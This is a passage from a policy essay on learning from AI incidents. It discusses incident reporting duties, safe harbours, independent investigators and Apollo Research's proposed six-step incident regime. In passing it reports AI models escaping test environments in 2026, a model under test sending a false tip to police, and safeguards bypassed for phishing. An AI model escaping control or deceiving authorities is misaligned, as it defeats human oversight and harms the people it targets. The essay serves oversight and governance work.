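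Some of the evidence fits Bensinger's worry. The Bulgarian fraud strengthened the Dutch crackdown on innocent parents. In November 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds responded to a series of AI security incidents by urging a national effort on AI-enabled cyber threats, including defensive AI systems. That may be sensible, since attackers will use AI anyway, but it means building more AI. On the other hand, the 2026 escapes led OpenAI to pause some of its training, which slowed at least one developer for a few weeks. The record shows a real possibility that a shock with a large effect would do harm, but nothing in it justifies odds of four to one.

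### Whether past disasters are the wrong comparison

A different argument, made in 2026, is that none of these precedents apply. Politicians could wait for a plane crash or a benefits scandal before acting because their own lives were not in danger. The first disaster caused by advanced AI could kill them along with everyone else, leaving no chance to regulate afterwards. If politicians come to believe this, they should act without waiting for proof, as they would if war with a rival power were possible. The argument's main precedent is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

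Fear for one's own survival can lead to an arms race as easily as to restraint. Governments that recognised the power of the atomic bomb responded by building it. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details. Personal danger did not guarantee cooperation during COVID-19 either. Countries competed for vaccines even though the disease had put a British prime minister and an American president in hospital.

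The argument would gain support if governments adopted burdensome limits on AI without a disaster, especially if the politicians responsible said they feared losing control of it. There are some early signs of this. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that three senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill. The report's sources said the main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, not an accident. California passed a law on reporting AI safety incidents in September 2025, well before the escapes. Three months earlier, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had advised the state to use modelling, simulations and historical experience as well as observed harms. But reporting is a light burden, and the law is weak evidence that the legislators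 who passed it feared for their lives.

The argument would be weaker if politicians accepted that AI could kill everyone and still put the race with China first, or if each new restriction followed an incident. So far neither Congress nor the European Union has limited how capable a model may be. There is little evidence yet that the argument predicts what politicians will do, though it may be right about what they should do.

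### Where the comparison is weakest

AI changes much faster than the systems in the older cases. When Congress passed its certification law after the MAX crashes, airlines were about to fly the same aircraft again. An AI model may be obsolete before an inquiry into it is finished, and rules written around its faults may not suit its successors. The survival test is also less informative for AI, because a rule could stay in force for five years while the systems it was written for went out of use.

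Secrecy delays the response further. The public learns of a plane crash within hours, but sometimes only the company can find out what its model did, and it may not notice. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The leading companies have agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but it is unclear how they use the agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Secrecy isn't new, but the government could still cancel the Robodebt debts and refund the money when the scheme's illegality became public.

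Governments may not be able to correct an AI disaster in this way. Every disaster in the record left a working government with investigators and time to learn. Nobody could study a disaster that left none of these, so the record is bound to make learning from disaster look safer than it is. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, a rule adopted five weeks later would help no more than one adopted five years later. The record is therefore a reasonable guide to how governments respond to limited incidents. Those incidents can help prevent a catastrophe only if they happen first and have similar enough causes for the same rules to work.

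### Proposals to make incidents count

Several proposals aim to learn more from small incidents, beginning with mandatory reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that, as of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. The July breach exposed gaps in the Californian and EU rules. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that Californian officials judged the breach to be below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU law does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) adds that the breach was reportable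 under EU law but that future incidents may not be.

GovAI wants reporting duties to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would close the gap that left the 2026 escapes outside reporting requirements. The White House's AI task force has also said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and in October it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the process.

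A reporting system also has to make companies willing to be candid. A good report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is information a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Wei and Heim studied nine American industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine discourages reporting. In aviation, voluntary safety reports solve this problem by going to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can keep the reporter anonymous.

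GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some protection when they report early and honestly. But a broad safe harbour might have spared Cruise from prosecution, so it would make more sense to keep an enforceable duty to report serious incidents and protect only reports of near misses. Anonymity will be harder to arrange than in aviation, since only a handful of companies run the most advanced models.

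Others want an independent investigator. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to examine AI-driven cyberattacks and companies' oversight failures (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported a similar call from outside experts. In November a bipartisan bill followed that would create a board to review both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

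Investigators are easier to trust when they can't make rules, and Wei and Heim credit this for much of the cooperation the NTSB receives. But the NTSB's recommendations work best in aviation, where the FAA can turn them into rules. After the Tempe crash, Arizona was free to ignore the NTSB's recommendations. An American AI investigator would have much the same problem, because no federal agency has authority like the FAA's over AI developers.

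A third approach is to draft measures before the next incident. Baird suggests a bipartisan commission to work out options for Congress, and cites the September 11 commission as one precedent. That commission was set up after the attacks, and starting before a disaster would be better. But a measure written in advance is designed for the disaster its drafters imagined, as the kill switch bill's exemption for structured tests shows. It may be safer to draft a law that lets regulators investigate and order repairs, and to choose the repair once investigators know the cause.

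### An incident regime, step by step

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research has proposed a regime along these lines for threats to national security. It has six steps and borrows from American rules on nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

1. Before releasing an advanced model, the company writes a "national security case", a safety case arguing that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, for example by helping with cyberattacks or escaping human control.
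2. The company treats any event that weakens a claim in that case as an incident, even if nobody was harmed.
3. It notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident.
4. If there is an immediate danger, the agency coordinates the effort to contain it.
5. The agency can then investigate the underlying cause, with access to the company's documents and to the model itself.
6. It can order changes to safety procedures at every relevant company, not only the one that reported.

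In Ortega's example, a company claims that its safeguards will stop people from using its model for cyberattacks. It then discovers that someone has used the model to write deceptive emails to electricity grid staff. The claim now looks doubtful, so the event counts as an incident. Six hours later the company phones the agency, which warns the grid's operators. After 20 days, with the danger contained, the agency starts to investigate and finds that the attacker used a new trick to get past the safeguards. It then orders companies to test their models against similar tricks before release, and to cover deceptive emails in their security cases if they don't already.

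This design does well on fit, because the agency chooses the remedy after finding the cause, and on reach, because the remedy applies to competitors too. It also partly answers Gwern, since each company commits in advance to what would count as bad news.

But the proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's prototype. Ortega accepts that companies could also write such cases for internal use. If OpenAI had done so, it would presumably have claimed that its models could not leave the test environment. The early signals it later admitted missing would have weakened that claim. If its staff had noticed them, OpenAI would have had to report them before the break-in.

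That proviso matters because the 24 hours start only when the company discovers the incident, and Ortega doesn't specify how hard the company must look for incidents. Under this rule, Anthropic could have taken more than two months to notice the false police tip and still reported it on time. Companies would also have a reason to claim as little as possible in their security cases, since fewer claims mean fewer incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and require certain broad claims. For all of this, the agency would need a permanent staff able to investigate the most advanced models. The FAA has struggled to fill its inspector posts, and an AI agency would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies it investigated.
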